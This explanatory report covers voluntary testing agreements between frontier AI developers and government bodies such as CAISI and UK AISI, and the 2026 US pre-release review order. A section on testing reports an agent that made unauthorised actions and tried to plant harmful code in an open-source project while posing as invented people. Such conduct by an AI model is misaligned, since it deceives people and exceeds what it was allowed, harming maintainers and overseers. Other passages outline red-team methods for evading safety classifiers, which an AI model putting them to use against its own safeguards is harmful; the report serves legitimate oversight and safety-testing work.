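# Voluntary Cooperation Between Frontier AI Companies and Government Agencies as an Alternative to Regulation

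## What is oversight by cooperation, and why do governments choose it?

Oversight by cooperation means that AI companies let government agencies examine their most capable models, or promise to meet safety standards, although no law requires them to. In a typical case, OpenAI voluntarily gave GPT-6 Astra to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, for testing before releasing the model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) ranks the model as the company's first at the Critical level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At about the same time, Anthropic, a rival developer, withheld its Mythos 5.1 from the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1* describes this as the first time the institute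 had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes this as a moving benchmark, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading developers, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

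A voluntary arrangement is an agreement, framework or pledge that a company may lawfully decline or leave, even if it has strong reasons to take part. Formal regulation means binding rules made under a statute, with legal penalties for breaking them.

Four agencies do most of the government's part of the work:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. It belongs to the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since taken a third name, which appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.
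- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are dangerous enough at hacking to fall under the American pre-release review. That review stems from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities to obtain defensive tools.
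- UK AISI, founded in November 2023, tests models before and after release. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### From self-regulation to licensing

These designs differ in how strongly they hold a company to its promise. Under pure self-regulation, the company writes its own rules and judges whether it has kept them, and no one else holds it to them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that contains the Critical threshold, is an example.

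A public pledge lets people outside government see what a company has promised. Meta, Google, OpenAI and other developers made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, followed that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Six companies signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), on 29 September 2026. President Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

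Under an access agreement, a company gives officials something they can examine themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first such agreements with the US institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Three months later, the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI Security Institute lists among its early pre-deployment evaluations (tests by outsiders before a model's release). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

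In a framework with legal backing, a statute or a presidential order sets up the procedure, but companies remain free to stay out. Executive Order 14409, for example, requires agencies to run a review but lets developers decide whether to submit their models. A statute could also reward companies that join, for instance with a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

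Formal regulation begins beyond that point. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). Such laws need not involve a licence, since a legislature can order a company to publish or report information and still let it release whatever it likes. At the far end of the scale, licensing makes it illegal to release a model without prior government approval. Some American officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

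An arrangement can also move along the scale while its text stays the same. The Center for American Progress argues that this happened in the United States in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. It argues that the controls turned the voluntary review into de facto licensing, where companies need approval in practice although no law requires it.

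### Six features of any design

Two access agreements can sit at the same point on this scale and still work very differently. Six features capture most of the variation.

1. Who takes part. A company may join one arrangement and skip the next. Microsoft has an access agreement with CAISI, yet its chief executive attended the White House meeting on the Accord without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

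2. Which models it covers. The American review applies to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A model that could help to design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI's own remit is wider and takes in biological and chemical weapons.

3. What the company hands over, and when. Testers who receive only the public product learn how well its safeguards work, and may learn little about what the model could do without them. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and UK AISI has tested OpenAI models without their public guardrails against cyberattacks. Timing matters too. Under the June order the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners, the organisations chosen to receive it ahead of general release.

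4. Who judges the result. The judge may be an agency, an auditor whom the company hires, or the company itself. UK AISI passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back, as described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The decision to release stays with the developer. Under the Accord, an external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

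5. What the company gets in return. Often it is free expert help. CAISI's staff found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They thought at first that the flaws were useless to an attacker. Then they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time, as told in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

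6. What follows a refusal. On paper, usually nothing. The Accord carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The June order is silent on the consequences of staying out, and the law firm behind Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) thinks that this leaves agencies room to develop incentives. There may also be a background threat, meaning the prospect that a government will impose something costlier if voluntary cooperation fails.

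### Why governments choose it

Many governments that want to examine frontier models have no statute that would let them. UK AISI, for example, cannot demand a model from anyone. The British government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a speaker in a January 2026 House of Lords debate complained that the plan had stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the US Congress as "frozen on AI" ahead of the midterm elections. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* covered a congressman's bill to give CAISI a statutory basis, which it lacked at the time.

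The British government has also defended voluntary cooperation on its merits. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that he knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained pre-release access by statute (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had gained this access by building a testing body the companies found worth working with. He argued that anyone who wanted to replace this arrangement should show that the replacement would deliver the same access. He did not rule out a later statute.

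Agencies can also revise an agreement much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and NIST cites this flexibility as a feature of CAISI's agreements. Recent testing shows why speed matters. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed in late June, failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks later, succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A regulation that based a danger threshold on that test in the summer would have needed rewriting by the autumn.

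Governments also choose cooperation because the companies have most of the expertise. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and the congressman behind the CAISI bill said it needs close to $100 million. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees. Staffs of this size depend on developers to explain how a system fits together. In the ChatGPT Agent work, CAISI's team first came to understand the product's architecture through early access from OpenAI. A regulator with the power to compel companies would still need this help, but companies might give it less willingly.

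Some of the information needed for oversight is secret. The American threshold for covered models is classified, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. A government may want to compare a model's abilities with what it knows about its adversaries' plans or about weaknesses in its own networks, and it cannot easily write that comparison into a public rule.

The last reason is competition with China. On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order, saying he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's lawyers cite reports that he feared the draft would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models, and that it would have asked for up to 90 days of government access, compared with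 30 in the version he signed. Narayan drew a different lesson from the same competition. Chinese developers release very capable models openly and outside British jurisdiction, so in his view stopping models is hardly practical, and a government does better to understand them early and strengthen its defences.

### The main objections

Companies can leave a voluntary arrangement. Two months after Narayan's testimony, UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may not have been responsible. The White House had reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. By October the institute was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Narayan conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian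 Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Although a British statute might not have helped much against a request from Washington to American companies, the voluntary agreement gave Britain no legal claim to access.

A second complaint is that the public cannot check what the companies and agencies do together. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that its review framework was final but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Officials had already told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story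 summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The British government publishes more, but selectively. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked which companies had supplied their latest models before release, Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. Secrecy that protects threat information can also hide a careless test or a favour to one company, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

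Rivals may not join, either. A developer that gives testers time with an unreleased model may lose that time to a competitor that does not. The competitor is then a free rider, benefiting from the public confidence and the warnings that others' cooperation produces without sharing the burden. Amazon's founder attended the Accord meeting without signing, and none of the six signatories is Chinese. Formal regulation would cover companies within a country's borders that decline to join, but it would do little about the absence of Chinese companies.

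### Timeline

- July 2023: Leading AI developers give voluntary safety pledges to the Biden White House.
- September 2023: Eight more companies make similar pledges.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign the first access agreements with the US institute.
- November 2024: The two institutes publish a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
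- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the US institute CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 21 May 2026: President Trump calls off the signing of a draft order on frontier models.
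- 2 June 2026: He signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- 3 August 2026: The White House declares the review framework final and keeps it unpublished.
- September 2026: UK AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release but gets no access to Mythos 5.1.
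- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the Accord.
- 4 October 2026: President Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy.
- 3 December 2026: Officials and the six signatories agree on dates for carrying out the Accord, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- 31 December 2026: Deadline for each signatory to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor.
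- 31 January 2027: Deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, and target date for a board committee's review of compliance.

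## How do government institutes test AI models by agreement?

An American access agreement is a memorandum of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding. The agreement sets general terms once, so the company and the agency need not negotiate from scratch for every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, each agreeing to give the US institute access to its major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

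The parties have since renegotiated both memoranda to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, NIST said on 5 May 2026 when it announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". NIST did not say which terms were new, but its emphasis had changed. Its 2024 announcement was mostly about safety risks and ways to reduce them, while the 2026 one was mostly about national security and international competition. Neither announcement gives a minimum number of days for a test, a list of what a company must hand over, or a procedure for settling a disagreement about the results.

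Within a week, the Commerce Department had taken its page about the three new agreements offline, but CAISI continued testing. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that visitors to the page got an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's site. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the department gave no explanation. NIST had also emailed the text to its subscribers.

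Its count of more than 40 completed evaluations, from the same announcement, is hard to interpret. NIST gives the number right after mentioning pre-release tests, post-release tests and other research, so the count probably includes all three. NIST also does not define "evaluation", which could mean anything from a short run of automated questions to months of attacks by experts.

### What the testers receive

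Several layers of safeguards protect a public chatbot. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate monitoring programs, called classifiers, scan the conversation and block some of what the model lets through. The company also bans accounts that set off too many warnings. A tester who gets a refusal from the finished product can't tell which layer worked, so the institutes also need versions with some of the layers switched off.

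The best-documented case of such access is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and ran through the release of GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave the institute "helpful-only" models (versions with certain guardrails removed), unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It switched off individual protections when the testers wanted to examine one part of the system alone, and turned off the account bans that would have kept locking them out.

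Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's similar arrangement with both institutes. The testers received versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to get past one defence after another. They also saw the scores Anthropic's classifiers gave each attempt. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a message got through, but the testers could use the scores to tell whether a small change had brought the attack closer to working.

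This kind of access gives testers an advantage over most real attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that some of UK AISI's discoveries would have been much harder for malicious users to make. A long list of faults from such a test is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was, and more useful as a list of problems the company could fix early.

### What they test, and where

CAISI focuses on national security risks, mainly hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Other departments have much of the relevant knowledge, so CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists from across government. They regularly give feedback and may take part in evaluations. The Department of Commerce has told CAISI to coordinate its test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The agreements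 also allow testing in classified settings, where the test questions can contain secrets.

Some tests are simple sets of questions. Scale AI and CAISI, under its new name, built one called DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could make something useful or something harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill. A correct written answer is only indirect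 evidence that a beginner could do the work in a laboratory.

Question sets are less useful for testing agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read every step can miss a huge mistake the agent made before booking the right flight. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

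Agents in tests of hacking ability can also act on systems outside the test. In the summer of 2026 UK AISI reported on 122 runs in which it had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Seventeen involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as its public Fable 5, without the safeguards on areas such as hacking and biology. In one run an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project, posing as several invented people to persuade the maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

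Anthropic said that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed to the episode. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. So the institute had found something important about the model, partly through a weakness in its own set-up. Testers learn the most about a model's abilities when its safeguards are removed, which is also when it most needs strict containment.

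### What the testing changed

OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI's team had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them. The team studied the product before release but attacked the released version, so the best-known American success under these agreements was partly a post-release test.

In its biological work with OpenAI, UK AISI searched by hand and with automated tools for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week. Over the three months or so before GPT-5's release, the institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to others by changing how it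 enforced its policies, and to others by retraining parts of its classifiers. OpenAI does not give a total for the faults it fixed.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Beating the full system required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing them would trigger a large number of warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned such a person before the attack was ready.

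Anthropic describes five kinds of finding but does not say how many individual faults there were. Government testers disguised harmful requests in several ways, used false context to evade the classifiers, and built an automated system that repeatedly refined a weak attack into a strong one. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness.

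The companies published both accounts themselves, on 12 September 2025, and had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. UK AISI welcomed the accounts and NIST referred to "concrete security improvements", so the basic facts are probably right. Selective reporting is a bigger concern. Neither company described a fault it had decided not to fix, or a disagreement with the testers about whether a model was ready for release.

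Newer documents suggest that UK AISI now contributes more than CAISI, at least in public. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found faults that the companies left out of these reports, especially in classified tests. Companies can also reuse findings to test later models. OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to make sure that the new model resisted them.

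### Would a legal duty get as much?

A statute can order a company to hand over a model and documents, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers build a custom test version in response to recent results, or tell testers which part of a safeguard they distrust. OpenAI and Anthropic gave this kind of help voluntarily in 2025. OpenAI built custom test configurations after seeing UK AISI's early findings. Anthropic shared its list of known vulnerabilities so that testers didn't waste time searching blindly, and stayed in daily contact with them during critical phases.

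The argument for relying on goodwill is that a legal duty would put some of this cooperation at risk. A company that expects a bad result to lead to a fine or a ban has reason to supply only what the law requires and to send every question through its lawyers. Under a voluntary agreement, the company sees the findings first and uses them to improve its product, so it has a reason to point out its own weak spots.

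Institutes can test openly released models without anyone's permission, so these models offer a partial comparison with testing by agreement. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to a passage quoted by Khanna (2026). Under an agreement, the developer has also committed to listen to the institutes' findings and can fix the faults they identify.

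Still, nobody has compared how open companies are under voluntary agreements with how open they are under a legal duty. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that a legal duty would have made it less open. Judging by Narayan's testimony to Parliament, access by statute also seems to be rare, so there is little experience of it to compare with voluntary access. Governments may not have to choose between the two. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as a copy of the model some weeks before launch, and leave the weekly meetings and custom versions voluntary.

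A developer wants to know about jailbreaks because they embarrass it and it can fix them, so in the 2025 work the company and the institutes wanted much the same thing. A company might be less forthcoming if it expected the testers to conclude that its model was too dangerous to release. Neither published account describes such a case, and under these agreements the institutes could only have offered advice.

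### When Britain missed a test

Companies can withhold models when testing relies on their goodwill, as UK AISI reportedly found in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September after giving access to comparable American organisations but not to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times story summarised by IT Pro. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. Reports emerged later that month that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

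Several things could explain why UK AISI lost access, but none fits perfectly. The most obvious is the White House's reported request to keep new models from the British testers. Yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch, so either the request came later or OpenAI did not at first follow it. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, but so was Mythos 5, which the institute had tested. Anthropic had also just paused some outside cyber evaluations after the episode with the open-source project. If that pause was the reason, the institute lost access partly because of what its previous test had found. Anthropic did not give a reason when the story was first reported.

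UK AISI might still have received the model later but, as Ticong points out, too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. How much the delay matters depends on the fault. A company can fix a flaw like the ones in ChatGPT Agent overnight, after release, with little harm done. If the model itself contains too much information about pathogens, the company may have to withdraw a product that customers already use, and it has a strong commercial reason not to.

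OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded from the 2025 work that testers find more faults through sustained collaboration than in a single evaluation before launch. The testers found the most complex faults after spending weeks learning a system's design. Companies now release major models so often that an institute may have to start testing the next one before it properly understands the last, and no published term of the American agreements entitles it to more time.

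### A small agency with no legal footing

Even if every company cooperated, the American arrangement would depend on an agency that the administration can redirect at will. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, although bills in Congress would do so. Transformer complains that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the model a few days earlier, but the test seems to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

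CAISI also has little money. Transformer estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its annual allocation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, so CAISI must have about 30 or fewer. Its staff are well regarded, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. But this small staff has to cover models from five companies as well as Chinese models.

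OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen CAISI. It argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully match federal expertise, resources and access. The company has a stake in this, since it wants one national safety regime for frontier models.

The agency's leadership has changed repeatedly. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 after a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which Commerce picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. Chris Fall, the replacement,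 resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It still had not done so in November.

This turnover is a particular problem for a voluntary scheme. Companies hand over models without safeguards and lists of their own weaknesses because they trust the people who receive them, and a new director has to earn that trust again. If Transformer is right about Burns, the White House also counted experience at a leading developer against a candidate, although few people outside such companies have worked on frontier models.

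CAISI's independence is in doubt too. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were asked in the autumn of 2026 to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that a closer connection to the president might bring the agency more prominence and money. The Commerce Department had already given CAISI tasks that could conflict. It must test American models for danger and also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This gives foreign governments a reason to want their own tests, though it doesn't mean that CAISI has softened any of its tests.

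Publication would be one way to reassure outsiders, which is why the June instruction to pause public reports drew protests from both parties. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the agency publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. In August Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt and complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The pause was not complete, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a foreign model that anyone can download, appeared on NIST's website in July. But for the unreleased American models that the agreements cover, the public has to rely on what the developers choose to publish.

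Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. The pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to jointly build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Some people in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

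## How does the American pre-release review of 2026 work?

Executive Order 14409 set up a review separate from CAISI's agreements and much narrower, since it concerns only hacking ability. Trusted partners get a covered model early so they can fix their systems before attackers can use the model.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the text the White House published assigned the design of the review to the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the homeland security secretary. The secretary of war was to act through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. The three secretaries had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, and had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. CAISI, which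 already had test agreements with the developers, therefore got only an advisory role, through NIST.

Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models' hacking abilities) and a threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold and must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, none of whom has a veto. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no firm right to see its own result. Because companies cannot look up the threshold, the law firm Latham & Watkins advises those whose models have significant hacking abilities to expect to approach the government.

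Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or misuse the model. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Section 2, which sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might benefit from covered models. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements over the list of partners, so if a developer wants to include a foreign bank and officials object, they have to negotiate.

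Clause (c) bars officials from treating Section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the order relies on none, so he probably had no choice. But the clause limits only the use of Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, ten days after the signing. Section 5 also denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days.

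### When do the 30 days run?

Under the order, the 30 days come before the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first such partner. The order does not set how long the partners then have exclusive access to the model. Many reports mistakenly describe the 30 days as ending at public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

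An invented example shows the difference. A developer called Larkfield has trained a model called Heron. The steps below follow the order, but the dates and the length of the partners' stage are made up.

| Date | What happens | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January 2027 | Larkfield's own tests suggest that Heron can find unknown software flaws. Larkfield asks the government whether the model is covered. | 3(b)(i) |
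| 25 January | The NSA director consults the other officials and designates Heron a covered frontier model. | 3(a) |
| 1 February | Larkfield gives the government access, and the 30 days begin. | 3(b)(ii) |
| February | Agencies test Heron. Larkfield and officials agree on partners, including a bank, a hospital group and a maker of operating systems. | 3(b)(ii) and (iii) |
| 3 March | The partners receive Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems. | 3(b)(ii) and (iii) |
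| 31 March | Larkfield releases Heron to the public. | None |

The public gets Heron 58 days after the government does. If Larkfield had followed the common misreading, it would have given the government access on 1 March. The bank and the hospital group would have had either to start work while the agencies were still testing or to go without a head start.

Unless the government relies on Larkfield's own results, it needs some access to the model before 25 January so that the NSA can run its benchmark. The order does not settle whether that earlier access uses up part of the 30 days. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, complains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the start of the review period, the grounds for extending it and the consequences of running out of time are undefined. De Mooy wants the release to go ahead by default when the time is up, unless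 the government names a legal power to stop it. Officials who were still worried on 3 March could ask Larkfield to wait, but the order would not oblige it to agree.

### How 90 days became 30

The administration had resisted AI safety rules until the spring of 2026. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, above all Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. In late April the national cyber director's office met separately with technology and cybersecurity companies and with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Around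 the same time, before any order gave it a role in early access, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Mythos preview to another 70 organisations.

A draft order was ready by 20 May. According to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026), it asked developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release and to also give certain critical infrastructure operators access. The Next Web later described the 90-day review as mandatory. Axios called the framework voluntary, and its description is probably more accurate because it had seen a readout of the draft.

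President Trump called off the signing the next day. He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (The Daily Signal, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, though some in the industry had reportedly wanted 14. The commerce secretary was reportedly added late to the list of officials consulted, which gave a mainly business-focused department a say in a process run largely by security agencies.

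The cut from 90 days to 30 is smaller than it looks, because the draft counted back from public release, while the signed order counts back from release to the partners. In the Heron example, the government has the model for 58 days before the public does, and it would have it for 90 if the developer gave its partners two months. The more important change is that the draft asked for at least 90 days, while the signed order asks for at most 30, so a developer could offer the government five days and still be within its terms.

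### What is in the unpublished framework?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House declared it final on 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials briefed companies in Washington and told them the document would stay private.

Accounts of who attended differ. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". According to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Officials may have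 held several meetings that day, some with more companies than others. Whichever account is right, most of the industry has not seen the document.

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources, chiefly in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). According to them, a covered model is closed (its developer does not release the weights, the numbers that make the model work), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This test also differs from the one in the order, which mentions only hacking ability and does not distinguish between open and closed models.

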